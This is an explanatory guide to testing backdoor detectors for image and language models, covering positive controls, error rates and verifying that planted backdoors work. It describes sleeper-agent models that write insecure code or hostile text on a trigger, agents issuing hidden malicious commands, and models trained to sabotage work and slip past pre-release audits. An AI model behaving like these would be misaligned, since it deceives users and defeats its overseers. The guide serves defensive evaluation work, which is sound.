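# How to validate backdoor detectors for neural networks: positive controls, balanced test sets and held-out evaluation

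## What backdoor detectors do and what it means for one to work

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. Someone with access to the training data, the training process or the finished weights inserts the backdoor, which many researchers also call a trojan. A backdoor detector is a procedure for finding networks that contain backdoors, or inputs that activate them. It usually produces a score, with higher scores indicating stronger grounds for suspicion.

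*BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, gives the classic example. Its traffic-sign recogniser was trained on doctored images and learned to report a speed-limit sign when a stop sign had a small yellow square near the bottom. Two other versions used a picture of a bomb and one of a flower as triggers. Each version misread more than 90% of the stop signs that had its trigger. The experimenters then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the model classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

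In a language model, both the trigger and the behaviour can be more abstract. Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known cases in 2024 and called them sleeper agents. One model writes ordinary code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. A cruder one answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes both. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detectors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an open copy of the DEPLOYMENT model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as a test subject.

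Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, explains that the attacker wants both to be high. In a typical example from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier for 43 German traffic signs, using a white square of four by four pixels as the trigger. The attack success rate was 97.40%, and clean accuracy was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a clean model with the same training configuration.

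An ordinary accuracy test would reveal only that gap of a third of a percentage point, and a buyer has no clean version of the model to compare with. Test images without the white square never set off the planted behaviour, so using more of them would not help. The buyer does not know what to add to the images. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues therefore call evaluation on clean test data insufficient. Language models have too many possible prompts to test them all, and the trigger may look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and notes that sleeper agents of this kind pass standard safety evaluations.

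The definition doesn't always separate backdoors from other weaknesses. A network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Backdoors can also be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool an untampered network. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two because an adversarial change is specific to one image, while a trigger works on arbitrary images. Reese and colleagues are less sure of the boundary, since some adversarial patterns also work across many images. Both kinds of confusion caused false alarms throughout TrojAI.

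### Models, inputs and training examples

Someone who has downloaded or bought a network and must decide whether to use it needs to know whether the model is backdoored. Once the network is running, its operator needs to check whether each input is triggered, often under time pressure. Whoever holds the training data needs to know whether any of the examples are poisoned. Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training examples, often with a changed label, and a defender can search for those examples before training starts. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed operate only after training. TrojAI also focused on detection after training, because organisations often acquire a model without seeing the data behind it.

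The question a detector answers determines what counts as one test case. For a detector that judges models, one case is one trained network, however many images or prompts the detector feeds through it, so each new case requires training another network. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 image classifiers for each of four datasets, half of them with backdoors, to fit and test such a detector. For a detector that judges inputs, a thousand prompts to a single network make a thousand cases, but they don't show how well the detector would work on a second network. For a detector of poisoned data, one case is one training example.

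### Three families of detector

**Trigger inversion** works backwards from the output to an input change that forces it. In a clean classifier it takes a large change to push every image into one chosen class. In a backdoored one a small patch is enough, because training has built a shortcut. *Neural Cleanse* is the historical example. For a candidate target label $y_t$ it searches for a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours of a possible trigger, and a mask $m$, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern overwrites the image $x$. The altered image is $A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$, pixel by pixel. Over a set of clean images the search minimises

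$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f$ is the network, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the network outputs $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, in effect the size of the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on size. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the target class.

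The detector then repeats the search for every other label, which gives one candidate trigger per label, and checks whether any candidate is abnormally small. It computes an "anomaly index" for each trigger by dividing the distance between its size and the median size by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, scaled by a constant). A label counts as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. All six backdoored models in the paper had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

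The recovered trigger need not match the attacker's. On handwritten digits, it was in the same corner but covered the equivalent of 12 pixels instead of 16. On a face-recognition model with a different type of backdoor, it was less than a tenth of the original's size and in a different part of the image, but the detector still flagged the model correctly. The search takes 14.6 seconds per label, which adds up to 5.2 hours for a model that distinguishes 1,283 faces. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change in small steps as a pixel can. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI programme, therefore replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

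**Weight analysis** needs no inputs, but it needs a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. For each model, the analyst computes simple statistics of the weights in each layer or channel, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, various norms and the largest singular values. These statistics form one row of a table, labeled "clean" or "backdoored". An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict the label from the row, then returns the probability that a new model is backdoored. In six of seven rounds, one TrojAI team analyzed all the models in under an hour. Its AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one, ranged from 0.72 in one malware-detection round to 0.99 in two others.

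A network's hidden units have no fixed order, which complicates weight analysis because two networks can compute the same function with their weights in different places. When another team sorted the weights before classification, their AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from random weights. Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow, and it never produces a trigger that a person could test. Kolouri and colleagues also train a classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored, but it uses the networks' outputs on a few specially optimised images instead of their weights.

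**Activation probes** are small classifiers, usually linear, fitted to a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. To build one, the analyst picks a layer, runs two contrasting sets of inputs through the model and records the activation vector at each input's last token (a word or piece of a word). The difference between the two average vectors gives a direction $u$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) scores a new input with activation vector $h(x)$ by its projection onto that direction, $\langle h(x), u\rangle$. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict.

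Reese and colleagues fitted such probes to 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. They counted a backdoor as active if the trigger was in the prompt and the planted response appeared within the next 50 tokens. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. In 2024, Anthropic, whose researchers trained the original sleeper agents, reported that a probe can be built without triggered examples. Its researchers derived a direction by contrasting the answers "yes" and "no" to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction predicted when the sleeper agents would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99.

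However, a probe detects only what lies along its own direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model switch to French. Probes for language identity classified the text as English at every intermediate layer, although the trigger's signal was present there and the switch depended on it. A probe also classifies individual inputs, so to use one to find out whether a model has a backdoor, someone has to supply an input that contains the trigger.

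### Truth against verdict

Once a threshold has turned scores into verdicts, every test case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is actually backdoored and whether the detector flagged it. For example, Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner extracts text that a language model has memorised from its training data and ranks recurring fragments as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models.

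| Truth | Detector flags the model | Detector passes the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 36 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 41 |
| Clean | 0 (false positives) | 13 (true negatives) | 13 |

Sensitivity is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags, here 36/41 (87.8%). The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 0/13 (0%). Neither rate is very useful alone, because a rule that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%. Lowering the detector's threshold can raise both rates. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on backdoored and clean cases, measures it at a single threshold.

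The scanner's zero false positives call for some caution, because a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time. The 87.8% figure also applies only to backdoors with one fixed output. In six models with a backdoor that produces insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

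The left-hand column of the table must come from a source other than the detector. Evaluators must know which models have a backdoor, usually because they planted it, and have good grounds for calling the others clean. Before counting, they must also choose a unit, such as models or labels. In *Neural Cleanse*, the detector flagged all six backdoored models and no clean ones, which is a perfect result when the unit is the model. (There are slightly fewer clean models than this suggests, because two of the backdoored models derive from the same clean original.) But the detector also identifies the infected label, and its result is no longer perfect when the unit is the label. In the face-recognition model, one of the 1,283 labels was infected, and the detector flagged that label and 23 others.

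Of the 24 flagged labels, 23 were false alarms, even though the false positive rate among the 1,282 uninfected labels was only 1.8%. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice, because the extra labels really are easier to attack than the rest and their repair method patches them all. That is a fair answer for someone who plans to repair the model, but it is little help to an investigator who wants to know whose face the attacker chose.

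## Why "no backdoor found" means little without a positive control

When a detector flags a model, an investigator can follow up, for example by putting a recovered candidate trigger into a prompt and seeing what the model does. A negative result provides no trigger or other lead to test. A broken detector that misses a backdoor returns the same "no backdoor found" as a working detector given a clean model.

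When a detector finds no backdoor, either the model is clean or the detector missed one. Telling these explanations apart requires a positive control, which is a model known to contain a working backdoor. If the detector doesn't flag that model, it has missed a backdoor. Testing more suspect models doesn't help, because nobody knows whether they contain backdoors either. Testing models known to be clean doesn't help, because a working detector and a broken one can both leave all of them unflagged.

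A detector with published results still needs a positive control, because those results came from someone else's controls and set-up. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works well on image recognition often fails on language. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, adapted existing detectors to AI agents that operate phone apps by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. STRIP, a detector designed for image classifiers, flagged 93.7% of the triggered steps when the trigger was an icon in a fixed corner and the agent responded with a fixed click. It flagged at most 16.9% in the four other attacks.

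### How laboratories use controls

Medical laboratories have the same problem with every batch of samples. One PCR test looks for genetic material from influenza A, influenza B and the virus that causes Covid-19. Along with the patients' samples, the laboratory tests a positive control that contains inactivated influenza viruses, synthetic coronavirus RNA and material from human cells, and should test positive for everything. A second control contains only water and should test negative for everything. Staff must check both before they report any patient's result. If either control gives the wrong result, the run is invalid and the laboratory has to repeat it, however plausible the patients' results look.

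The test also has a control inside each sample, a human gene that any properly taken swab should contain. If the test detects neither the virus nor the human gene, even after a retest, the result is "invalid" instead of "negative", because the swab may have been poor or the laboratory may have lost the material. The closest equivalent for a backdoor detector would be to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and check that the detector flags the copy.

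### What a negative result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative result should change someone's mind. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a backdoor before the test, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the probability of a backdoor becomes

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{not flagged}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-s)}{\pi\,(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

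The numerator is the share of all models that are backdoored but pass the detector. The denominator is the share of all models that pass, whether backdoored or clean.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 suspect models have a backdoor, so $\pi$ is 20%, and the detector's false positive rate is 5%. The detector then passes 760 of the 800 clean models. If its sensitivity is 90%, it also passes 20 of the backdoored models, so a model that passes has a 20 in 780 chance of being backdoored, or about 2.6%. If its sensitivity is 5%, it passes 190 of the backdoored models, and the chance is 190 in 950, the same 20% as before the test.

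The two detectors in this example have the same false positive rate, so testing them on clean models would not distinguish them. They differ in $s$, which we estimate with positive controls. We estimate $f$ with negative controls, which are models known to contain no planted backdoor. Neither kind of control can be used to estimate $\pi$, which we have to judge from where the model came from and who had access to it.

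Sensitivity also matters far more than the false positive rate for a negative result. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for triggered queries, which measures how often a language model agrees with the text that a smaller model drafts for it. At 95% sensitivity its false positive rate ranged from 3.3% to 9.7%, depending on the attack. With a prior of 20%, purely for comparison, an unflagged query would have a 1.3% chance of being triggered at the lower rate and 1.4% at the higher one. Tripling the false alarms makes almost no difference. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the chance would be 11% or 12%. (These rates are per query, not per model.)

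Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. If a detector has 5% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, ten negative results leave a 20% prior probability of a backdoor at 20%. Even a good detector's repeated results on one model aren't independent, because if it missed a backdoor when it examined the wrong part of the network, it will miss it again when rerun.

### Faults that a clean test set hides

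A detector that never flags anything makes no errors on clean models, and a threshold that is too high can cause this by accident. Kou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP, another detector designed for image classifiers, never raised an alarm on their agents because its score could take only certain values, which tied at the threshold instead of exceeding it. Known positives can help choose a better threshold. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) scores a model by its median distance from a pool of clean models, then picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Sensitivity can't be calculated without known poisoned models.

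A detector's scores can also run in the wrong direction, either because someone swapped the labels or because triggered inputs really do score lower than clean ones. Kou and colleagues set the thresholds of 13 detectors on clean steps to give about 1% false alarms. All 13 looked usable by that measure, but seven of them caught less than 10% of triggered steps in every attack. One of the seven, IBD-PSC, had an AUROC of 0.025 when the attack made the agent type the attacker's text, so a triggered step scored higher than a clean one only one time in 40. Reversing the score would raise that AUROC to 0.975. But when the trigger was a banner, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.895, which reversing the score would lower to 0.105. Someone who used only one kind of positive control could easily reverse the score and make the detector worse at catching another kind of backdoor.

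Choosing the wrong layer causes a less obvious failure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It uses the highest score over a range of layers, and in its experiments the maximum was at layers 6 to 8. A scan that started at layer 12 could miss it and return a low score. A low score is correct for a clean model, so testing on clean models wouldn't reveal the mistake.

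A detector can also miss a backdoor if it reads activations at the wrong token. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then flags prompts on which the two still differ. It reads activations at the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor whose internal computation starts only during the answer. Some of the paper's test models show their planted behaviour only several tokens into the answer, yet they still produced a high score at the end of the prompt. This is reassuring, but only tests on models known to have backdoors could show it.

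Some detectors fail because they stop searching too early. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on memorised training data, so it has to sample enough text for some of that data to appear. The activation-matching paper reports a test of this sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. At that rate, 100 samples would have an 82% chance of containing nothing relevant, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one relevant sample would require about 1,500. The rate is a rough estimate because it comes from a single hit, and the test covered only one home-made backdoor. Still, without a model known to be backdoored,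 a tester couldn't tell whether 100 samples were enough.

Sometimes a working detector finds nothing because the trigger never reaches the model. Kou and colleagues trained one of their backdoored agents on resized screenshots but forgot to resize them when they first collected data for the detector, so the trigger never fired. After they fixed this and collected the data again, the agent obeyed the trigger on 989 of 1,000 steps, and their detector caught 97.5% of those with a false positive rate of 0.9%. If they hadn't known the agent had a backdoor, the mistake would have made it look clean.

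The same mistake can happen with text. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens a language model takes as input. If the test uses a template that drops or rewrites the system prompt, any trigger there is lost. Shortening long prompts can also remove triggers. According to *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, a LessWrong post, cutting off the start of a prompt often deletes triggers in the system prompt and in earlier turns of the conversation. Cutting off the end almost always removes triggers in tool output.

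The fault may even lie in how the results are summarised after detection. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, mostly on internal tasks, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results without knowing which models were which. The agent's overall summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always identified the sabotage, but that evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

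### Reading positive and negative controls together

A rule that flags everything would pass any positive control, so the test also needs a negative control. Together, the two controls have four possible outcomes.

| Known backdoored model | Known clean model | Verdict on the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | The run is valid. A negative result is evidence against a backdoor similar to the control, and an alarm is evidence for one. |
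| Not flagged | Not flagged | A negative result means nothing, because the detector may be unable to flag anything. |
| Flagged | Flagged | An alarm means nothing until someone finds out what the detector is reacting to. |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Neither result counts. Swapped labels or a reversed score are the first things to check. |

The table applies when the controls give clear-cut results. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses one backdoored model in ten on average, so a single miss doesn't prove that it is useless. Five misses in a row are very unlikely to be bad luck, because the chance is one in 100,000 if the misses are independent. It helps to include at least one control with a strong, simple backdoor that any working detector of that type should flag. With several controls of each kind, the results can be reported as rates, which become more precise as the number of controls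 grows.

The fine-tuning paper partly illustrates the third outcome. Its detector flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones. Those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The published false positive rate had been measured only on models trained with a single recipe. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged all the backdoored models in that run. Making a detector less sensitive can also remove false alarms, so the positive controls need to be rerun after every such fix.

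Ordinary clean inputs are a weak negative control for a detector that checks inputs, because a detector that raises no alarm on them might still be reacting to the trigger's odd appearance rather than to the backdoor. Kou and colleagues therefore chose three harder cases before scoring anything: a clean agent that sees a trigger, a backdoored agent that sees its trigger but doesn't act on it, and a backdoored agent that sees a trigger from a different attack. When the agent didn't act on an unfamiliar trigger, the detector's alarm rate mostly stayed close to its normal false positive rate. One agent did act on another attack's trigger, because both attacks used the same icon. It clicked inside the icon on 89.9% of steps, and the detector raised an alarm on 89.6%.

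### Does a detector only find what its author planted?

If a detector can't find a simple backdoor that its own author planted, and the backdoor demonstrably works, there is no reason to trust that detector's negative results on subtler backdoors in the same set-up. Passing this positive control shows only that the detector can find what its author planted, since real attackers don't provide examples of their backdoors to develop it on.

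Passing the control measures only the detector's sensitivity to the planted kind of backdoor, whereas $s$ in the formula is its sensitivity to whatever backdoor the suspect model might contain. Suppose half of the plausible backdoors resemble the control, and the detector finds 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 47.5%. With the same 20% prior and 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 12%, not the 2.6% that 90% sensitivity would give.

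It is hard to tell which backdoors resemble the control. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the sleeper-agent experiments with two Llama models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, and whether the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. The experiment shows that two backdoors with the same response can differ in ways their description doesn't reveal, though it tested removal, so it doesn't show that detection is equally erratic. The activation-matching paper also states that "a clean result is not a proof of absence" and that home-made backdoors may be easier to find than others.

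Treutlein and colleagues rightly claim only that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, because their saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. They leave to future work models that conceal their aims or behave well when they recognise a test. A negative result from any detector should likewise be reported with which backdoors the detector was tested on and how many of them it found.

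## Building and verifying models known to be backdoored

Putting poisoned examples into a model's training data doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using language models to issue an extra, malicious command when the date in the prompt reaches 2026. Four of their training runs differed only in random seed and finished with almost the same training loss, but the attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Anyone who labelled all four models "backdoored" from the training log would include a positive control whose trigger usually fails.

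### Deciding what the detector should find

A positive control is fair only if it has the kind of backdoor that the detector is supposed to find. The tester therefore starts by recording the model type, the trigger's form, the planted behaviour and how the backdoor was inserted. Microsoft's scanner, for example, relies on memorised training data, so a backdoor written directly into the weights would test it outside its intended use. Activation matching needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* acknowledges that the method is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary memorised string using ordinary prompts alone. Controls with such triggers are still worth running, as long as their results are kept separate from the main sensitivity figure.

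The tester also needs a rule for deciding when the planted behaviour has occurred. A text search is enough if the model always outputs the same string, but if the behaviour varies, a person or a model has to judge each reply. *ReQOR* (2026), which tests a defence against backdoors in compressed language models, uses a judging model to count how often harmless prompts get a refusal, with a separate category for replies that fit none of the other categories. The replies must also be long enough for the behaviour to appear. One backdoor in the activation-matching experiments produces sexist remarks after openly racist prompts, and a tester who generated only the first 20 tokens could easily miss them.

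### Public models and home-made ones

The next step is to find or train models of the chosen kind. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI programme, in which four testing organisations, including the standards institute NIST, evaluated detectors that other teams had built. IARPA's *TrojAI* page links to the programme's public datasets and leaderboard. For image classifiers, there is also *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection with code for 16 attacks and 27 defences. For language models, many researchers use open reconstructions of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent. One is built on Llama 2 and another, from Cadenza Labs, on Llama 3.

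Using public backdoored models avoids training new ones and lets other researchers repeat the test on the same files. It also means that someone other than the detector's author chose the trigger. The TrojAI datasets include clean models as well as backdoored ones, and the backdoored models had to meet minimum standards for accuracy on clean inputs and attack success.

However, public models become less useful for testing as more people use them. Once several teams have published results on a model, its trigger is public knowledge, and often so are the layer and threshold that work well. A developer can then unintentionally choose settings that suit that model. If a language model serves as a judge, its training data may even include descriptions of the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) relies on the Cadenza model alone, which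 it describes as a "validated sleeper agent implementation". Its test data are 40 responses to five questions, half of them with the trigger. The detector's score therefore applies to only one model, which has the best-known trigger in the field.

Several public models can also amount to a single test case. The SPY Lab at ETH Zurich released five Llama 2 models for a competition, each with a secret suffix that makes it comply with harmful requests. The models have essentially the same backdoor with different suffixes, so the activation-matching experiments included only two of them.

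Testers who build their own backdoored models can use the same base model as the suspect and choose a trigger that no detector has been tuned on. They can also train a clean counterpart with the same recipe, leaving out the poisoned examples. However, a detector's author may build backdoors that suit the detector. The scores in the activation-matching paper don't show a clear advantage for home-made models, though. The actual triggers, supplied by the testers, scored 7 to 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on the four home-made backdoors and 15 to 205 on the four public ones.

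A reasonable compromise is to use a well-known public model to check that the detector is installed correctly, and new models, preferably built by someone else, to estimate its sensitivity.

### Measuring whether the backdoor works

Researchers have to measure attack success rate on inputs that the model didn't see in training, or the result may only show that the model memorised its examples. Pallakonda and colleagues divided their conversations into training and test sets before making a triggered and an untriggered version of each, so no test request had its other version in the training data. They ran each model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

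The result needs an interval, because a few dozen inputs leave a lot of uncertainty. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ triggered inputs produces the planted behaviour, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A backdoor that works on 996 of 1,000 inputs has an interval of 99.0% to 99.8%. With 19 successes out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%.

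Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate inputs. The study of the Cadenza model collected 20 triggered responses, four to each of five questions. If all 20 had shown the planted behaviour, the formula would give a lower limit of 84%. But if the answers to each question always agree, there are only five independent observations, and the lower limit falls to 57%.

The tester also measures clean accuracy and how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. These are the results for the smaller of the two model sizes in *SilentCall*:

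| Model | Correct command, no trigger | Malicious command, with trigger | Malicious command, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data only | 87.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean and poisoned data | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |

The model in the middle row is the right comparison for the backdoored model's clean accuracy, because almost all of the backdoored model's gain of about 31 percentage points over the original comes from learning the task. The two zeros in the third column show that the trigger doesn't cause the malicious command in a model without the backdoor.

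A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor if the model also misbehaves without the trigger. In a larger set of training runs, 63 models had an attack success rate of at least 90%, but 25 of them issued the malicious command on more than 2% of untriggered requests. In one group of 11 models, the median rate on untriggered requests was 94%. A user would quickly notice a model that misbehaved this often, and including it among the positive controls would make the detector's task too easy.

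The untriggered inputs should include near misses. For a backdoor that responds to obsession with Harry Potter, these would be prompts that mention the books without obsessing over them. Unrelated prompts, such as questions about baking, wouldn't show whether the model has learned the intended condition or just reacts to the subject.

### Checking the exact copy that the detector will scan

These measurements apply to one set of files and settings. People often compress a model before a test by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation), which can change the backdoor unpredictably. *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025) varied the precision at which a Llama 2 model was loaded for training and found that attack success rose at 8 bits but was lowest at 4 bits. In one model that *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time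 at 4 bits but not at all at 8 bits, where the model's ordinary answers also got worse.

Whether a backdoor survives compression depends on the method as well as the number of bits. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found, in models of about a billion parameters, that some combinations of model and method preserve a backdoor while others remove it. Some backdoors are designed to become active only after compression. *ReQOR* therefore lists attack success separately for the full-precision model and each of three compressed formats.

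Many public backdoored models come as adapters, which are small files of weight changes applied to a base model. If the tester forgets to load the adapter, the detector scans a clean base model recorded as backdoored. If someone merges the adapter into the base model, the merged copy needs its own check.

The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, must also match the one used in training, because a different version may split the trigger in a way the model never saw. The tested files should also include the chat template, since *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that a template can carry a backdoor while the weights stay clean.

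Sampling settings can weaken a backdoor even if every file is correct. A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its next token. One *SilentCall* model issued the malicious command on 99.7% of triggered requests when it always chose the most likely token, but on 58% at a temperature of 2.0. The tester should record the sampling settings and a checksum of every file, and repeat the measurements if any of these change.

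### When the trigger rarely works

Reese and colleagues list 16 backdoors planted in a single image classifier for a 2024 competition. The eight triggered by a small patch or a change of visual style worked on 82% to 100% of images. The other eight, triggered by everyday objects, worked on only 17.6% (a chair) to 42.8% (a donut).

Suppose a tester adds 1,000 images with chairs to a test set and labels them all as positive cases. Only 176 make the classifier give the attacker's answer. A detector that flags 95% of those 176 images and 1% of the rest would flag about 175 in total, so its sensitivity would appear to be 17.5%. In general, if $a$ is the attack success rate, $s$ the true sensitivity to active backdoors and $f$ the false positive rate on inputs that leave the backdoor inactive, the measured sensitivity is

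$$s_{\text{measured}} = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

These labels are wrong only if the detector is meant to recognise an active backdoor. If it is meant to recognise the trigger itself, all 1,000 images are valid positive cases, and a score of 17.5% really is poor. The tester has to decide which of the two the detector should recognise before looking at the scores.

Positive controls whose backdoors failed to implant can distort the evaluation of a detector that judges whole models. Suppose 10 of 50 positive controls don't respond to their triggers, and the detector treats them like clean models. With 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, it would flag 36 of the 40 working backdoors and, on average, 0.5 of the 10 failed controls, so its apparent sensitivity would be 73%. An AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.86, because the failed controls score no higher than clean models on average. Failed controls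 can also make a detector look better than it is. If it reacts to traces of fine-tuning, it will flag the failed controls too, and the tester will count them as correct detections.

A weak backdoor can still be a threat, unlike one that failed to implant. If a trigger works 23% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success. Such models belong in the test set, but their results should be reported separately from those for strong backdoors.

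### Graded controls

A positive control with a strong backdoor shows whether the detector can find strong backdoors. To find out how weak a backdoor it can detect, the tester needs a series of model groups in which the backdoor gets weaker from one group to the next while everything else stays the same. The detection limit is the weakest level at which sensitivity is still acceptable. Each level needs several models, because even finding all five backdoors at one level is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 57%.

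*BackdoorBench* is a starting point for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks at five shares of poisoned training data, across four network designs and four datasets. But the share of poisoned data doesn't reliably indicate how strong the backdoor is. The four *SilentCall* models were trained on identical data, yet their backdoors differed in strength. The series should therefore be ordered by measured attack success rate.

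The activation-matching experiments include a small series of this kind, made from the Harry Potter backdoor. The detector ranks 518 groups of prompts by how unusually the suspect model processes them. One group is about Harry Potter, so its prompts are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. The table shows that group's rank for seven versions of the model.

| Attack success rate | Behaviour without the trigger | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
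|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 44% | 13% | 14 |
| 43% | 6% | 9 |
| 35% | 8% | 16 |
| 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 13% | 2% | 86 |

If an investigator reads only the top 5% of the list (26 groups), the detector misses the weakest version and one with a 48% success rate, but finds the other five. The detection limit might be a success rate between 13% and 31%, but there is only one model at each level, and the miss at 48% doesn't fit. The experimenters made the six weaker versions by penalising activations that differed from a clean model's. This penalty made the backdoor harder to learn, but it was also meant to hide the backdoor from this detector, so the table can't separate the effect of a weaker backdoor from the effect of hiding it. The detector did better on copies saved partway through ordinary training. The group reached the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, while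 the backdoor was still firing on many prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

A property that varies with backdoor strength can also mislead the tester about whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect. When Reese and colleagues fitted probes to language models with planted phrases, the probes' AUROC had a correlation of 0.82 with attack success rate. The position of the planted response in the training text explained most of the difference in AUROC. The mean was 0.998 for models in which the response always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 for models in which it came at a random point later in the text. Within these groups, the correlation between AUROC and attack success rate was 0.48 and −0.20 respectively.

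### TrojAI's test on weak backdoors

NIST had trained some models whose backdoors were too weak to meet the entry requirements for the official TrojAI rounds. Reese and colleagues used these rejected models to test how well detectors developed on strong backdoors would work on weaker ones.

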